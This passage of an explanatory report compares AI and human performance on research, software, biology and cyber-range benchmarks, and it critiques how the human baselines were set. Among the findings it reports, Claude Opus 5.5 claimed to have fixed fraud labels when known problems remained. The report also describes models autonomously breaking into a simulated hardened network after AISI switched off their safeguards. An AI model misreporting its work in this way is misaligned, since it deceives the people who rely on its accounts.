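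The choice also changes the date when AI caught up. A bar 0.85 doublings higher takes about two and a half months longer to reach when the multiplier doubles every three months. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 14 months, the delay would have been a year. The spread of one doubling is invented, but Jaffe and Sherburn report large differences between experts. With a spread of two doublings, the best of three would be 3.2 times as efficient as a typical expert, and the delay at the current rate would be five months.

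It makes sense to use the best human attempt because some recruits lose interest, misread the instructions or know less than their CVs suggested, and a company would not staff a project with them. But part of the winner's lead is luck, such as a first idea that happened to work. The best score also rises with the number of people who attempt a task, even if they are no more skilled.

A company can pick the best of several AI attempts too. Six attempts by Opus 5.5 cost about $1,700, less than a fifth of the cost of one human attempt, and validation scores are a reasonable guide to which one to keep. A comparison of what a laboratory gets for its money is therefore biased against the AI if it averages the AI's attempts but uses the best of the human ones.

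A higher bar divides every model's multiplier by the same number, so it doesn't change the rate of improvement, which is what forecasters mostly need. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the parts of research taste they did not measure improve as fast as the parts they did.

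### Choosing between research proposals

One of those parts is deciding which research is worth doing. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience, were recruited from a fellowship programme and a research centre, and were paid at professional rates. Four researchers scored each proposal and had about six minutes to do so. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, for about four more minutes per proposal, and revised their scores.

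Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate human accuracy, they checked whether researchers who had not been in that discussion also scored the preferred proposal higher. Excluding ties, they did 77% of the time.

The 77% is therefore the rate at which researchers agreed on pairs that somebody felt sure about. Before any discussion or filtering, they agreed on only 53% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%. The discussions showed that some of the disagreement came from one researcher misreading the proposal (17% of cases) or from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23%). One researcher's quick opinion of a typical pair would be much less reliable than the 77% suggests.

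The 60% may also overstate the AI's ability. Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of 5.2 points, so if the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested had all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. The same effect raises TasteVal's human bar, but here it raises the AI's score. Some evidence suggests that the top model, Claude Fable 5, was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it improved similarly when it rated proposals one at a time. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

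Some of the models' errors have little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

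More seriously, nobody carried out the proposals, so a model with better judgment than the ten researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them where they were wrong. A reader of the LessWrong post *TASTE* also objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion, because people had about ten minutes per proposal, and models used few tokens and could not search the web.

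TasteVal and TASTE give such different results partly because only TasteVal gives feedback, so a researcher who sees a bad score can try another idea. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score helps by withholding it, along with the validation data, on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so people might have lost just as much. The drop is still what one would expect if AI's research skill depends heavily on having a score to improve.

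### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

In software, an automatic test checks whether a program works, but maintainers also care whether they can read, extend and trust the code. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

In the study behind that statement, published in August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's changes passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed them manually, it found none fit to merge as written. Common faults were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. Repairing a change that had passed would have taken a person a little under half an hour, on tasks that took people about 1.3 hours on average. The 38% score therefore represents tasks on which the AI had done much of the work but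 had not finished it.

METR repeated the comparison in March 2026 with better reviewers and more code. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by AI models released up to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. When they reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR's figure of one half allows for this strictness. Without the human changes, readers might have blamed the AI for rejections that any contributor would have faced.

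Human contributors normally get comments from a reviewer and revise their work, while the agents had a single attempt. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision. The result also predates the current generation of models.

In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) collected 60 tasks from engineers at staff level or above, who typically lead a company's hardest technical work. Their employers include NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Google and Meta. Most of the tasks use private code from three companies, and the requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster".

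Each task has a hidden list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all the most serious ones. More than half of these concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent noticed a risk or honestly reported what it had checked. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, reads the agent's record, runs its code and judges whether the attempt meets each criterion.

One task asks for a spelling correction in a file that controls a company's servers. The correction is trivial, but applying it could replace a component that distributes traffic, and a good engineer would warn about that first. In another, a user of a charity app asks to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new system for this, which passed 267 tests, although the app already had the feature and Opus had come across the code for it. Ten of the 60 requests rest on a false premise, which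 contest problems never do.

By mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 51% and Claude Opus 5.5 46%. GPT-6 Astra passed 31%, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than a fifth. The gap between Sonnet and Opus is within noise, but Opus tended to investigate more deeply, while Sonnet made more careful claims. In a task about unreliable fraud labels, Opus repaired more of the data but reported that it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained, and it failed.

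Heiner and colleagues conclude that agents do not yet reliably act like staff engineers. But they don't report how a staff engineer would score on the same tasks, and that score could be well below 100%. Two engineers who graded the same work agreed on only 85% of verdicts, and a typical task has about six criteria that can each fail an attempt. If the grader wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that an attempt had met, a flawless attempt would fail about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

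The choice of tasks also works against the AI, since every task began with a leading model's mistake and none was chosen because staff engineers get it wrong. The 52% is best used to compare models and to show that serious failures of judgment still occur in work that runs correctly.

### Limits of professional baselines

Benchmarks often lack a human score because getting one is expensive. FrontierSWE's 34 tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language and training a weather-forecasting model. An agent gets up to 20 hours for each task and makes five attempts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, but the benchmark has no human baseline. A person would probably need far longer than 20 hours to rewrite git.

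*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that such a baseline, with two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At TasteVal's average wage, 3,200 hours of work would cost about $380,000. But only about half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks succeeded, so getting two successful attempts per task would roughly double the wages, before any costs of recruitment, bonuses or computing.

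Evaluators therefore limit their use of people. TasteVal had about three people per task, PaperBench compared AI with people on three papers, and TASTE used ten raters. METR's effort was larger, but it lacks reliable human times for some tasks and uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks instead. METR's machine-learning and cybersecurity contractors also had less experience than its software engineers, so the baseline is weaker in machine learning, the field that matters most for AI R&D.

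TasteVal's interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differ so much between its eight tasks. Different people attempted each task, so the interval also reflects some of the chance variation in who was recruited, but it cannot reflect a weakness that all the recruits share.

Unfamiliarity is one such weakness. METR's contractors took many times as long as maintainers on small fixes in code they had never seen. TasteVal's reading time gave its experts a better start, but they still had to learn an unusual way of working, in which they could neither write nor see code. The monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' experiment descriptions per attempt, usually because they had left out details, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten chip-hours and the last ten, so they were learning the system during the test. Rejected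 descriptions used no chip time, which limits the damage to the experts' scores.

The recruits may also differ from the staff named in the risk thresholds. Someone who can spare 67 hours for contract work is probably not in the middle of a major project at a leading AI company. If current staff were twice as efficient as TasteVal's best recruits, Opus 5.5's multiplier would drop from 2.3 to 1.15, but AI would make up the difference in only three months at the recent rate of improvement. A gap in talent therefore matters less than it seems. The gap would matter more if staff had an advantage that grows with the length of a project, such as knowing which ideas the company has already tried. No test with outside recruits can measure that advantage.

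The tasks are probably a bigger problem than the people. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that fit on one chip and that a computer can usually score in under ten minutes, and they acknowledge that this may overstate AI's ability at the frontier. They rate their tasks 7.5 on METR's 16-point scale of task messiness, about twice the rating of METR's original time-horizon tasks. But they left out some of the most important features of real research, such as unclear goals and the need to coordinate with others.

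An AI that beats experts on TasteVal may therefore still be unable to run a research programme. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a different test, InnovationEval. The two findings are compatible, because an AI can help a company a great deal by designing good experiments for a fixed problem while the company's own researchers still decide which problems to work on.

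## What happens when AI does research and engineering inside companies

Tests with outside recruits leave out what a company's own staff know about their projects. Records of AI use inside a company reflect that knowledge, because staff give the AI their actual work, including old code and unclear requests. These records can also reveal effects that no test would look for. For example, several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen during 2026 and that one team had stopped holding sessions. But outside a test, nobody controls which tasks the AI gets or how much help it has, and nobody knows how the staff would have managed without it.

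### OpenAI's research tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of the work its researchers delegate to coding agents, grouping tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes.

Success varied even more by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. In the earlier GPT-5 example, success fell by a similar amount when tasks lengthened from 27 minutes to eight hours. Monitoring tasks may be shorter than serving tasks, which would explain some of the gap. But the gap is wide enough that an average success rate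 at "research" is a poor guide to any particular part of it. If a project needs one task of each kind, and success at one is independent of the other, agents will finish both unaided only about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25).

Serving code, the work with the lower rate, is also closer to contest programming, because both require code that is correct and fast. In July, an OpenAI system beat the world's best contest programmers. Over the next three months, agents at OpenAI finished a quarter of their serving tasks without help. The comparison is loose, because the contest system had extra computation and researchers may have delegated mostly hard serving tasks. But a likely reason for the low rate is that serving code, unlike a contest entry, also has to fit into a large existing system.

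### Which tasks researchers delegate

The rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better agents. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If one delegated task in ten is monitoring and the rest are serving, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 30%. If half are monitoring, it rises to 52%.

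Some shift of this kind probably happened. In September, OpenAI listed monitoring among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January. But researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would push the success rate down. Models also improved a lot on fixed tests such as TasteVal over the same months, so better choices about what to delegate probably don't explain the whole rise in the success rate.

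The 46% is also a share of delegated tasks only. Anthropic has published a figure closer to a share of all research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long people would need to do them, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

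### The automated research intern

In September, OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern", a claim that met a deadline its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set in October 2025 (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*).

OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, but does not specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may need. An agent that needs a person to step in on most half-day tasks could qualify if it sometimes completes a task that would take a person a few days. The word "intern" suggests a comparison with junior staff, but the definition doesn't require OpenAI to measure how junior staff perform. It also leaves out much of what makes an intern useful by the end of a summer, such as having learned how the team works.

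### OpenAI as its own examiner

For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unknown or uncertain.

Excluding uncertain outcomes can change a result a great deal. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 30 succeed, 35 fail and 35 are uncertain. The published success rate would be 30/65, or 46%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably also easier for agents than tasks whose success is debatable. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison, so the November figures are not a direct continuation of the September series.

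Counting only unaided successes can also make agents look worse than they are, because a researcher who steps in after ten minutes to save time turns a possible unaided success into an assisted one. Researchers may come to step in less often simply because they are running several agents at once and have less time to watch each one.

The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the sessions. OpenAI sells these agents, so it benefits if they look capable, though it also has reasons not to look as if it is approaching a risk threshold. Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording can matter. Its public version put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible.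 Both versions can be honest, but only readers of the private one could tell how close the estimate was to two.

That discrepancy is public because Anthropic let METR into the company. METR's staff worked there over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outside examination is clearly better than self-assessment, even though Anthropic could redact what METR published.

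### What an agent's working day is worth

Measures of how much people use AI look far more dramatic than measures of what they get from it. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025 (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, *The Shift to Agentic AI*), but research did not go 50 times faster. By the November report, agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in mid-August. eWeek points out that the August figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

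In a survey in the November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the full team without them, each remaining person does the work of about 1.67 people (1/0.6). The agents then add about two thirds of a researcher's output while running for 5.7 workdays. By this rough conversion, about eight or nine agent-days are worth one human day.

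Even this may overstate the agents' contribution. A team that had to shrink would presumably lose its least productive members first, so the remaining 60% would produce more than 60% of the output. If labor and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, 1.67 times the labor makes algorithms improve only about 1.3 times as fast. The survey also asked people about a hypothetical trade, and METR has found answers to such questions hard to rely on.

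The kind of work agents help with matters as much as how much they help. Researchers interviewed for the report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. METR found that the speedup at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training there, though the company's researchers saw "signs of life".

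### Programmers with and without AI

A controlled experiment can measure AI's effect on work without relying on anyone's opinion. In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

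The models in that trial are long out of date, and so is the 19% slowdown. The developers' estimates are still relevant. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. They misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points even though they did the work themselves, so they are not reliable judges of how productive AI makes them. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's survey too. The slowdown also fits METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors, because an agent that starts without context is less useful to someone who can fix a bug in five minutes than to someone who would need an hour to find it.

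METR started a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

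This is a selection effect on tasks. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the time overall, but if the developer submits only the tasks it doesn't speed up, the experiment measures no saving. Developers' use of AI in their ordinary work had made its effect harder to measure, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

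Larger studies use records software teams already keep. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and other researchers (July 2026), followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

Doubling the number of pull requests while the share reverted stays the same is good evidence that developers can produce far more changes without breaking things more often per change, but weaker evidence that they got twice as much done. Developers told to double a count can split their work into smaller pieces, and a useless change may never be reverted. The same revert rate on twice as many pull requests also means someone has to deal with twice as many reverted changes.

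Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

### Bottlenecks

One reason for the gap is that coding is only part of making software. If coding takes up a fraction *f* of the work and becomes *s* times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

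$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a release takes ten days, with four spent coding and six spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, so *f* is 0.4. If AI makes coding five times faster, the four days shrink to 0.8, the release takes 6.8 days, and the team works 10/6.8 ≈ 1.47 times as fast. Coding is then only 12% of the job, so a better coding model would add little. Making coding instant would raise the speedup only to 10/6 ≈ 1.67.

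In the results of Demirer and colleagues, the 180% increase makes *s* 2.8, and the 30% increase in releases makes *S* 1.3. The formula then gives an *f* of about 0.36, so even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

But an increase in coding activity doesn't measure how much faster coding has become. If every release needed a fixed amount of code, code and releases would grow at the same rate. In a 2026 LessWrong post about Anthropic, Kwa, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, similarly argues that if non-coding work takes half of people's time and is a strict bottleneck, no speedup in coding can more than double the amount of code. A larger increase means that people are also writing code they would not have bothered with before, which is probably worth less on average. If the 180% figure is accurate, Demirer and colleagues' results imply about 2.2 times as much coding activity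 per release (2.8/1.3). Some of the extra activity may have gone into better tests or useful prototypes, and the rest presumably went into projects that never shipped.

AI research is also limited by computing power for experiments, and views differ widely on how much. Anthropic's risk threshold refers to a doubling of the overall rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that reaching that rate would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed from AI among its staff, which would be a factor of about 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

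The formula helps explain how estimates can end up so far apart. If research labor replaces coding in the formula, a doubling requires an *f* of 0.63 when *s* = 5 and 0.51 when *s* = 40. Neither estimate came from this formula, but close to a bottleneck, a small difference in *f* means an eightfold difference in how productive researchers must be.

### Users' ratings against benchmark scores

Field data can also test whether a model that scores higher on benchmarks is better to work with. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, across 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users. In each comparison, the software randomly assigned every new conversation to one of two models. After each piece of work, users could rate the agent from one to five stars.

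Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, even though GPT-5 had beaten it on six of seven related benchmarks. Conversations with GPT-5 also had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people gave up earlier.

They then matched users' tasks to the benchmarks. These are the changes from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5:

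| Task | Change in benchmark score | Change in user rating |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +21.8% | +4.0% |
| Fixing automated build and test runs | +28.9% | +24.1% |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | +1.8% | +7.5% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | +15.8% | −6.1% |
| Research using several sources | +14.6% | −7.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −0.8% | −4.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | +19.0% | −17.9% |

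For the two Claude models, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between the two kinds of change. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report −0.11 in the text and −0.18 alongside the data, and conclude that benchmark gains do not always reach users. But the seven pairs of numbers in the table have a correlation of about +0.30, so both negative values appear to be wrong.

With only seven task types, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and none of these does. Some of the rating changes are based on as few as 35 ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, two averages of 35 ratings each will typically differ by about 7% by chance. The 18% drop for writing code from scratch and the lower overall rating for GPT-5 are harder to attribute to chance, so they provide better evidence than the correlations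 do that a higher score does not guarantee more satisfied users.

Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of good work. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and users who gave one tended to write more messages. A user may like an agent because it replies quickly and sounds confident, then discover bugs in its work a week later. The benchmarks are limited too, because they mostly test whether an agent can finish a well-specified task alone, while the median user in this study sent ten messages.

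Random assignment is the study's main advantage over OpenAI's figures, because users could not save the easy tasks for the better model. OpenAI could also send a random tenth of its own researchers' requests to the model they were using in March. Both models would then get the same mix of tasks, and the difference in their success rates would measure how much the agents had improved.

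## The same question in biology and computer security

AI has also beaten skilled people on convenient tests in biology and computer security, so these fields are a useful check on the lesson from programming. The main worry in biology is that AI will help people make weapons they could not have made alone, and in computer security that it will help people break into networks or break in by itself. Evaluators in both fields have since moved to tests that are closer to the dangerous work, with very different results.

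### A written test for virologists

In 2025 Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of written questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. The best AI models outscored most of the expert virologists who took the test, even though those experts answered questions from their own specialities.

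The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

The lower of OpenAI's two biology thresholds, High, concerns novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches it by giving novices enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat, and that help has to go meaningfully beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. To test for this, an evaluator has to compare novices who have AI with novices who don't, and a virologist's score can't replace either group's results.

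### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes close to this comparison. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before finding out which group they were in.

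Participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks stood in for skills needed to make a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
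| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row reports the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance, and it shows no sign that AI helped. They had picked the AI models partly for their VCT scores, so models that did well on that test made no visible difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers, so blocked answers are a less likely explanation.

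AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The difference in growing cells just missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and reached it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). But these tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double both P values.

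Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later added an analysis that pools all the tasks. Their best estimate from it is that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

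The models are also old. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. GPT-5 scored far below the best models of 2026 on TasteVal. A gap that large is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current models, even though designing machine-learning experiments is a different skill from helping a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

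### Why a better adviser may not make a better novice

Experts wrote the VCT questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. Novices have to work out what to ask, and they may not notice when an answer is wrong. In one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong details. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

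The novices also used the models differently from how a benchmark tests them. Most VCT questions include an image, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Using AI more did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to show how to handle something in a video than to describe it in text. Over the weeks, the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

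A large gain in knowledge can turn into a small gain in success. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of having correct instructions, from 40% to 80%, and a novice with correct instructions manages the hands-on work one time in ten. Overall success then rises from 4% to 8%. In groups the size of those in this trial, that means about three successes without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But twice as many people would be able to do the work, which could matter a great deal for risk.

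Written tests are more useful for ruling risk out than for measuring it. A model that scored near zero on the VCT would have been little help to a novice. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't measure how much novices gain, since some of the information the AI provides is already on the internet.

### Flag contests and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams look for weaknesses in systems the organisers built for the contest, and score points by retrieving hidden pieces of data called flags. Like contest programming problems, the challenges are self-contained and easy to score automatically.

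Evaluators often reuse contest challenges without having human teams compete alongside the AI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews about fifteen benchmarks, including Cybench, which consists of 40 professional-level tasks from four contests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sorts its own capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". An AI that solves an expert task has completed something that somebody judged to be expert level, but it has not necessarily outperformed expert teams in a live contest.

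A simulated network, or cyber range, is a larger test in which the AI gets a starting point and a goal and has to find its own way through many connected machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. AISI built the range because even expert flag tasks test skills in isolation, while real attacks require dozens of steps in sequence.

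| Date | Result on AISI's tests |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Models begin to solve expert flag tasks |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview solves 73% of expert flag tasks and completes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | A newer version completes The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network in 3 of 10 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra completes a hardened network in 12 of 12 attempts |

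Shah (2026) reports the May results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The second network simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before.

### The hardened network

AISI published the last result in the table on December 1, 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

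| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Both Astra models did original security research to get in. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built some of their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier networks.

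*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions from AISI's technical report that made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching for an attack or responding to one. One standard protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details.

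Other differences could have helped or hindered the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy is small, with no cloud services or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search through. AISI also considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of only 78% would do that about 5% of the time. More importantly, all twelve runs were on the same network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy with its configuration error, but they are much weaker evidence about its chances on a different hardened network.

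Some headlines compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, a little over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9 notes that this compares passing a test with building one. For a human baseline, professional attackers would have to attempt Zero Energy from the same starting point.

### Flag tasks as an early sign

Models began to solve expert flag tasks in April 2025, a year before any model completed The Last Ones and about 19 months before AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra. The dates of that test come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Someone who had taken the first expert flags as a warning would have been right.

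But AI has been improving at nearly everything, so it will usually pass the easier of any two tests first. The length of the warning also depends on which score counts as success. If success means solving 73% of expert flag tasks instead of the first few, the warning before The Last Ones disappears, because Mythos Preview reached both milestones in the same evaluation, and the warning before Zero Energy shrinks to seven months.

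Flag-style tests also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on single challenges in attacking networks and 85% on those in finding and exploiting weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. The difference between the models was much larger on Zero Energy than one would expect from these averages: GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

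Long sequences can turn small differences into large ones. If an attack has 32 steps and a model must get each one right, its chance of completing the whole attack is *p*³², where *p* is its success rate on a single step:

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 99% | 72% |

In a real attack, a model can retry a failed step or find another route, so a single failure matters less than it does in the calculation. The calculation still helps explain how a model can go from almost never completing a network to usually completing it while its scores on single tasks rise by a few points. Flag scores were a reasonable sign that network attacks were coming, but they did not predict well when they would arrive.

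Success in programming contests was a similarly loose warning of computer security ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is comparable to the model behind OpenAI's AtCoder wins in July, did not complete Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Within about four months, a newer model completed Zero Energy on every attempt.

In computer security, an AI can do the work itself and immediately see whether it has succeeded, whereas in the biology trial a novice had to ask it questions and then carry out the work. This is probably the main reason good scores on short tests led to results on larger ones so much sooner in computer security. AI R&D is closer to computer security because most of it happens on computers, but research often lacks the fixed goal and clear definition of success that Zero Energy had.

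Defenders could also make a large difference. Irregular scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 51% on evasion and GPT-6 Astra at 52%. Zero Energy did not test whether a model could avoid detection by a security team, so it left out the only one of these three skills in which the newer model barely improved.

### Which people each threshold needs

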